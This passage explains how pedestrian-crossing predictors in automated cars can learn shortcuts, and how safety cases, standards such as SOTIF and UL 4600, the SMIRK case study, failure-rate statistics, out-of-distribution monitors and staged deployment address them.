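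The two-town example resembles the unfavourable case. Its Bayes' rule calculation was a simple generative classifier, yet it gave more weight to the zebra crossing than to the pedestrian's movement. A network that models the whole image must learn about the movement as well as the road markings, but the movement won't necessarily determine its answer. A generative approach looks more promising for pedestrian detection, because the body is usually a more consistent sign of a person than the pavement beneath.

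None of the five benchmarks in the study contains driving data. Speed is also an obstacle to using the image classifiers in a car, because they add noise to an image many times and check, for every possible answer, how well the network can remove it. Li and colleagues say this currently takes too much computation to be practical.

### What lidar and radar can fix

Adding lidar or radar gives the network information that a camera may miss. A camera depends on light from the scene, but lidar supplies its own, so it can detect a person in black clothing on an unlit road. Lidar also records the body's shape, which can reduce a detector's dependence on the colour or pattern of clothing. Radar measures distance and speed and copes better than a camera with fog and glare. Either sensor could have helped in situations like those in the Tesla investigation.

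Heavy rain and fog scatter lidar's light, and radar gives only a coarse outline of a person. The network also has to combine the sensors' signals well. Of the three cars in the IIHS clothing tests, two had radar and two hit the dummy in more than 80% of runs, so at least one car with radar hit it that often.

Adding sensors doesn't stop a model from learning shortcuts about how pedestrians behave. Uber's car in Tempe had cameras, radar and lidar, and it detected the woman it hit in time, but its software predicted the wrong path for her. Even with perfect measurements of a pedestrian's position, a crossing predictor could learn to expect people to cross whenever the car recording the data slows down. Lidar might make this shortcut easier to learn, because the model can infer the car's speed from precise changes in its distance to parked cars and buildings.

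Developers can check what an extra sensor contributes by training the same predictor with and without it, then testing both versions on two kinds of scene. If the sensor helped in dark or foggy scenes, that would mean it had improved visibility. In clear scenes where people cross away from zebra crossings or in front of a car that isn't slowing, both versions may miss the same people.

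## Safety cases that combine the evidence before and after deployment

A developer who has found and reduced some shortcuts still has to decide whether the car is safe enough for the road. Developers usually justify that decision with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It consists of a main claim, smaller claims that support it, and evidence for each.

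### What the standards require

Carmakers have long followed ISO 26262, a standard for hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. But a pedestrian predictor that relies on zebra crossings can create a hazard while working exactly as its developers built it. ISO 21448, known as SOTIF (safety of the intended functionality), covers such hazards and became a full standard in 2022.

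SOTIF divides situations into four areas, described in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022). The pedestrian examples here are illustrative.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Engineers have checked that the car yields to an adult on a zebra crossing by day | Engineers have found that the car brakes late for people in reflective strips |
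| **Unknown** | The car would yield to someone carrying a ladder, but nobody has checked | The predictor expects people to cross only at zebras, and nobody has noticed |

Engineers use testing and analysis to look for unknown hazards, then try to make the known ones safe by changing the system or restricting where it may drive.

A triggering condition is a circumstance that exposes a system's limitation and can lead to a hazard. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) traces how a limitation in a learned model leads to harm. In the two-town example, the limitation is the network's reliance on zebra crossings, and the triggering condition is a person who steps into the road somewhere else. The car then doesn't slow unless another part of the system corrects the error. Engineers can intervene at several points, for instance with more varied recordings or a separate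 emergency brake.

SOTIF also requires numerical acceptance criteria for risk, and validation targets, which are test results that would show the system meets those criteria. The requirements must be precise. Burton's example, "detect a pedestrian in the road", is too vague until engineers specify the distance, how much of the person may be hidden and how many times in a row the system may misclassify them.

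ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components in road vehicles. It covers safety requirements for the component, the selection and checking of data, testing, the assurance argument and monitoring in use. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the safety case for an entire autonomous product. It lists topics that the developer must address and requires measurements in service that can show when an assumption in the safety case is wrong. None of these standards prescribes a particular test for shortcuts or an acceptable rate of pedestrian collisions, so developers have to propose both and defend them to an assessor.

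### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, a UN forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have an audited safety management system, use credible test environments and monitor their vehicles in service. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human. Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026) adds that manufacturers must provide structured evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk, which is close to requiring a safety case.

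The rules don't cover assisted driving, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, so they probably don't apply to systems that a human must supervise, such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving. Countries adopted identical rules under two international agreements. The 1958 agreement allows a vehicle produced in one member country to be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such mutual recognition.

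Reports differ on when the rules take effect. The Korea Herald quotes a UN official who expects January 2027, while WAM reports that they take effect about one month after adoption. The two agreements may have different timetables. China is drafting more detailed mandatory standards based on the UN rules, according to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, a Bulgarian news report.

The benchmark of "a competent human driver" is hard to apply because a good average can hide worse results for a small group, such as pedestrians wearing reflective strips.

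### SMIRK, an openly published safety case

Most companies keep their safety cases private. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a complete one in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. It covers the learned component of SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that they built in a driving simulator.

SMIRK's radar detects an object and calculates the time to collision. If that is less than four seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A second network then checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes every check, the car brakes at full force.

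The operational design domain (ODD) is deliberately small. It covers single-lane country roads with clear markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead, at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at constant speed.

The researchers followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York in England. It has six stages, which together produce 34 pieces of evidence:

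1. **Scope.** The team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and "ghost braking" for something else.
2. **Requirements.** They turned these hazards into measurable limits, such as missing pedestrians in no more than 7% of images within 50 m.
3. **Data.** They generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones. They used three of the eight pedestrian characters for training, two for internal tests and three for final verification.
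4. **Training.** They trained the detector and checked it on the internal test data.
5. **Verification.** Engineers who had not helped to develop the network tested it on the last three characters, a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.
6. **Deployment.** The team tested the complete system in simulated driving.

The table gives the verification results. The distance is up to 80 m except where stated.

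| Measure | Detector alone | With the familiarity check | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images with a correct detection | 96.1% | 94.4% | At least 93% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | At most 7% |
| False detections per 100 images | 0.21 | 0.015 | At most 0.1 |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | At most 1% or 3% |

(Some images contain no pedestrian, so 100% correct detections was not possible.)

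Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met every requirement, but they give two values for the last limit. The written requirement allows two or more misses in 1% of sequences, while the results tables use 3%. With the familiarity check switched on, SMIRK meets only the 3% limit.

### When the safety check rejects a person

SMIRK needed the familiarity check because the detector alone produced too many false detections. But within 80 m, the check removed 2,762 correct detections of pedestrians along with 307 false ones. All the correct detections it removed were within 50 m, where the car has the least time to brake.

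Of the 2,762 detections lost to the check, 2,546 were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman. The training characters wore casual or business clothes, so the check probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar. The published counts imply that SMIRK missed the construction worker in roughly 8% of images within 50 m, which is above the 7% limit, although the average for the three characters is well below it.

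The internal tests did not reveal this. On those two characters, who also wore casual or business clothes, the check removed 431 false detections within 80 m and only 20 correct ones.

The hazard analysis assumed that a human driver could usually brake for a pedestrian SMIRK missed but could do nothing about ghost braking, which is a reason to reject doubtful detections. A driverless car has no human driver to brake for a missed pedestrian, so a design that rejects doubtful detections would be much harder to justify.

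### What SMIRK's tests leave open

In simulated driving, the complete SMIRK system braked at the first opportunity in all 25 main pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker, and never braked for a shape. It still hit the pedestrian twice. In one of these runs, the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, so the brakes barely reduced the car's speed. SMIRK met its requirement to start braking when a collision was imminent, even when the collision was unavoidable.

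The 25 scenarios are a small sample of the 2,430 combinations of distance, speed, appearance and direction that the researchers defined. They chose the scenarios so that every pair of conditions, such as a child and a fast car, appeared together at least once. This method could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are present together.

The simulator was simpler than a real street. Almost nothing in the background changed apart from moving clouds, and every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The detector had to reject only five geometric shapes, whereas on a real street it would also have to distinguish people from statues, posters, signposts and bins. Borg and colleagues warn against using SMIRK in a real vehicle.

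SMIRK also provides little evidence about crossing prediction. It assumes that the pedestrian will keep moving at the same velocity, so it does not predict whether someone at the kerb is about to step out. Its roads have no zebra crossings, and the car was stationary when researchers collected the training images. Two of the best-known shortcuts therefore could not appear in the training data, and the safety case does not show how well AMLAS would expose them.

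### An argument about marked crossings

A developer could claim that, within the ODD, the system recognises people who cross away from marked crossings as early and as reliably as people who cross at them. This is a better claim than "crossing prediction does not depend on a marked crossing", because a good predictor should take the markings into account.

The developer could support it like this:

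| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The training data include enough exceptions | Counts of people who cross away from markings or wait beside them, by city, age and time of day | Most of the exceptions come from a few streets |
| Markings affect the prediction only as much as they affect people | Scenes with markings added or erased, and measurements of how often real pedestrians cross in each case | The prediction changes much more than real behaviour does |
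| The predictor rarely misses people away from markings | Recorded crossings from streets absent from the training data | The miss rate exceeds the agreed limit, overall or for a group such as children |
| The whole car responds equally well | Track runs with the same dummy, speed and lighting, with and without markings | The car brakes later without markings |
| No written rule ignores unmarked crossings | A review of the prediction and planning code | A rule like the one in Uber's car in Tempe |

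Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. Edited scenes can isolate the effect of crosswalk markings, but the editing software may introduce flaws. Recordings of real crossings don't have those flaws, but marked and unmarked places differ in many other ways. A track test includes the planner and the brakes, but only a few dummies. If the car passes on the track while the predictor fails on recordings, the emergency brake may have hidden the predictor's mistake.

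Some errors could affect several rows at once. If engineers use the same map to decide which crossings are marked in every test, a mistake in the map will corrupt all the comparisons. The model may also recognise a crossing from something other than the stripes, such as a dropped kerb, a traffic island or a signal post. Erasing only the stripes would then have little effect, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the shortcut was gone. An attribution map that highlights the kerb could reveal this mistake.

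Before the tests are run, an assessor should ask the developer to write down which results would defeat the safety case. Otherwise the developer can easily explain away a bad result, for example by calling a difficult street unrepresentative.

### How many encounters are enough

The third row of that table needs a number. Suppose a system goes through n independent encounters without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ, or approximately e^(−np) when p is small. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%:

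e^(−np) = 0.05, so p = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

To show that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000, a developer needs about 300,000 encounters with no failures. If there is one failure, the number rises to about 474,000. SMIRK's 25 successful scenarios would show only that the failure rate is below 12%, even if they had been a random sample of real encounters.

The encounters must also be independent. Multiple images of the same person are not independent encounters, and SMIRK's verification set has over 200,000 images of just three characters. If people cross in groups of five and the system either detects the whole group or misses it, 300,000 people provide only 60,000 independent results, and the bound becomes 5 in 100,000.

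More seriously, the result depends on where the encounters took place. Suppose a predictor fails in 10% of the encounters where its shortcut does not hold and never fails in the rest.

| Share of encounters that break the shortcut | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 20% | 2%, or 1 in 50 |

The same software could therefore have a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 in a city where nearly everyone crosses at markings, and 1 in 50 in a city where a fifth of people cross elsewhere. Burton notes that any measured failure rate depends on the mix of critical and ordinary situations, and that nobody knows this mix exactly for an environment as complex as a road.

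Targeted testing helps when engineers know what breaks the shortcut. If they collect 3,000 independent crossings away from markings and the system handles them all, the upper bound on its failure rate for such crossings is 0.1%. These crossings then add at most 1 in 100,000 to the overall failure rate in a city where they make up 1% of encounters, and at most 1 in 5,000 where they make up 20%. The developer can recalculate this for each city by counting how people cross there, provided that unmarked crossings are as difficult there as in the tests.

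Targeted tests can't find a shortcut that nobody has thought of, so developers still need large amounts of ordinary driving in varied places. This driving belongs to the part of SOTIF that deals with unknown hazards. Burton argues that such black-box testing usually won't be enough by itself, so developers also need evidence about the model's weaknesses and about how well the rest of the system catches its errors.

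### How a car can detect unfamiliar scenes

An out-of-distribution detector monitors for inputs unlike the training data, and the simplest kind uses the network's confidence in its answer. If a classifier gives its top answer a probability of 0.55, the anomaly score is 0.45, and the monitor rejects any input with a score above a chosen threshold. This method fails when the network gives a wrong answer a high probability, which is common with unfamiliar inputs.

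SMIRK's check uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. Because the autoencoder was trained only on the training images, it should rebuild similar images well and others badly, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK doesn't use this check for objects less than 10 m away, where the autoencoder couldn't reliably distinguish a cylinder from a person.

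A monitor that detects unfamiliar inputs may work with one network but fail with another. Henriksson and colleagues tested three such methods on four image networks. One test, which ought to be easy, was to distinguish photographs from random coloured noise. The ODIN method had an AUC of 0.95 with the DenseNet network but 0.06 with VGG16, where it almost always rated noise as more familiar than photographs. The images were small and unrelated to driving, but the result is a good reason for developers to retest the monitor whenever they change the network it protects.

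*Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) presents a more recent anomaly detector for trajectory predictors. It splits the last few seconds of a road user's recorded movement in two and predicts the second half from the first. Because the second half has already happened, the detector can calculate the prediction error immediately. Its anomaly score is the size of the error's gradient, which measures how strongly the network's internal values would have to change to fit the observed movement.

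The detector's test used vehicle data that included two cities absent from training (Ann Arbor and Tel Aviv), as well as rain, sleet and snow. The detector's AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.57 for the best earlier method. Prediction error alone gave an AUC of 0.51, so almost all of the useful information came from the gradient.

An AUC of 0.71 is a clear improvement but still poor for a safety monitor. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of familiar scenes would catch only about 19% of unfamiliar ones. The study also doesn't test the detector on pedestrians. Someone waiting at the kerb has hardly moved, so the recent past gives such a detector little information.

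### When the scene looks familiar but the correlation has changed

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss a shortcut that no longer works. In the two-town example, the new town contains the same four combinations of step and zebra as the training town. People who step out away from a zebra are less common in training, but they still make up 11.5% of the people in the training data, so the detector doesn't flag them as unfamiliar. It therefore raises no alarm in the new town, even though the model predicts a 17.4% chance of crossing for someone whose true chance is 80%.

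A monitor that examines a whole week of driving could do better. The two cues disagree for 23% of pedestrians in the training town and 50% in the new one, which is easy to detect over a few hundred encounters. But a third town could have streets that look the same and each combination of cues exactly as common as in training, and differ only in that drivers rarely yield, so people who step towards a zebra crossing usually stop and wait. No monitor that examines inputs alone could detect this change, because only the outcomes differ.

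A model can mispredict whether pedestrians will cross even when the scenes look familiar. To detect this, the developer has to check the model's calibration on live data by comparing its predictions with what people then did. Suppose the system gives each of 50 people a 17.4% chance of crossing. About nine of them should cross. If 40 do, the model is badly wrong for that kind of encounter. People may cross because the car slowed down, so engineers should compare encounters in which the car behaved similarly.

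Outcome checks are also too slow to protect the first few people a failure endangers. They can lead a company to withdraw or retrain a system, but only the car's other defences can prevent a collision in the meantime.

### Comparing traffic between weeks and cities

Companies also need to know whether a change in road-test results comes from the software or from the traffic. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for distinguishing the two, developed with data from the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi.

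A network first summarises each recorded scene as 64 numbers. A classifier then uses these numbers to predict which of two datasets the scene came from. If the datasets are alike, it will do no better than chance, which is 50%. With the driving software unchanged, the classifier was right 53.3% of the time for two different weeks in one region, and 66.5% for two regions in the same week. Traffic therefore differed much more between the regions than between the weeks.

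For small differences, the method also finds the kinds of scene responsible. From one week to another, these included more U-turns, more large vehicles cutting in and temporary changes to the road. The researchers then reweighted such scenes in the old data to match how often they occurred in the new data. In two tests, this predicted the rate of uncomfortable driving in a later week to within 1% of its true value.

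This is encouraging for week-to-week comparisons, but discomfort is much more common than hitting a pedestrian. The correction also assumes that similar scenes have the same results in both datasets, so it can adjust for a new mix of known situations but not for a correlation that has changed. For the predictor that fails in 10% of encounters away from markings, reweighting correctly predicts an overall failure rate of 2% if the share of such encounters rises from 1% to 20%. But if people in the new city often step out from between parked cars, and the predictor therefore fails in half of the encounters away from markings, the true rate is 10%. The correction will still give 2% unless the 64 numbers capture that difference.

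### Entering a new city in stages

A cautious developer can treat each new city as a test of the safety case. Human drivers first record the streets, and engineers count how often people cross outside marked crossings, at night, in groups and in front of moving cars. If a situation is much more common than in the previous city, the engineers recalculate the failure rate and collect more examples.

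The system can then run in "shadow mode", in which it makes predictions while a human drives. The developer can use this to test the marked-crossing claim safely on local streets, but not to test for the speedometer shortcut, because a human is still braking for pedestrians. The developer can test for the shortcut only in a closed-loop simulation, on a track or on the road with the system in control and a trained person ready to intervene.

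Engineers then need to investigate each intervention. They can rerun the scene in simulation to estimate whether the car would have hit someone without the intervention, and should count it as a software failure if so. Counting only actual collisions would make the software look safer than it is, because the supervisor prevents some of them.

A developer can start driverless service in the conditions where the evidence is strongest, perhaps in daylight on roads with a 40 km/h limit, and add night driving, rain and faster roads as the evidence grows. An ODD limit works only if the car can detect when it is about to leave the domain. A rule against driving in dense fog is of little use if the car doesn't detect the fog or detects it too late. NHTSA found this kind of delay in Tesla's visibility warnings.

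### What the car does when it is unsure

SMIRK does not brake for objects that its check rejects as unfamiliar. Once the check has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, regardless of later images. A driverless car could instead slow down whenever the same check rejects an object. The better choice depends on the likely harm from missing a pedestrian and from slowing unnecessarily, including the risk that a following driver hits a car that slows for no obvious reason.

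An independent emergency brake gives further protection because it can use radar or lidar to stop for any solid object in the car's path, without classifying it or predicting what it will do. But it acts only when someone is already in the way or about to be. At 40 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 14 m to stop. If a person steps out 10 m ahead, the car will still hit them at about 28 km/h. A correct prediction a second earlier could prevent the collision.

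A developer can multiply the failure rates of the predictor and the emergency brake only if the brake's rate was measured on cases that the predictor missed. For example, if the predictor misses 10% of unmarked crossings and the brake fails to prevent a collision in 10% of those missed cases, the combined rate is 1%. The missed cases are probably harder than average for the brake too, since a child hidden by a van is difficult for both systems.

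### Testing again after an update

A clean record of 300,000 encounters applies only to the software version that produced it. D'Amour and colleagues found that a retrained network may fail on different inputs, so the developer can't assume the old bound still holds.

Repeating every test mile after every update would be impractical, so developers can instead run the old and new versions on the same stored encounters and examine the cases where the results differ. Suppose the new version fixes 40 old failures and introduces 10 new ones, eight of which involve children. The developer should not release it, even though it has 30 fewer failures overall. Developers also need to repeat the edited-scene and track tests for each known shortcut, and the tests of any out-of-distribution detector that uses the network's internal values.

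Stored encounters can't show how pedestrians would react to a car that now drives differently. The new version therefore also needs closed-loop tests and a gradual release, first to supervised cars and then to a small part of the fleet. The recall query into Waymo's school-bus repair shows why the company should define a successful repair in advance and keep measuring after the update whether the repair meets that definition.

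The safety case should also state which results would make the company suspend driverless service. For the marked-crossing claim, the company could suspend service in any area where the upper bound on the rate of missed crossings rises above the agreed limit. With a limit of 1%, a new area would need about 300 independent unmarked crossings without a miss to meet this rule, and a supervisor would have to stay in the car until then.
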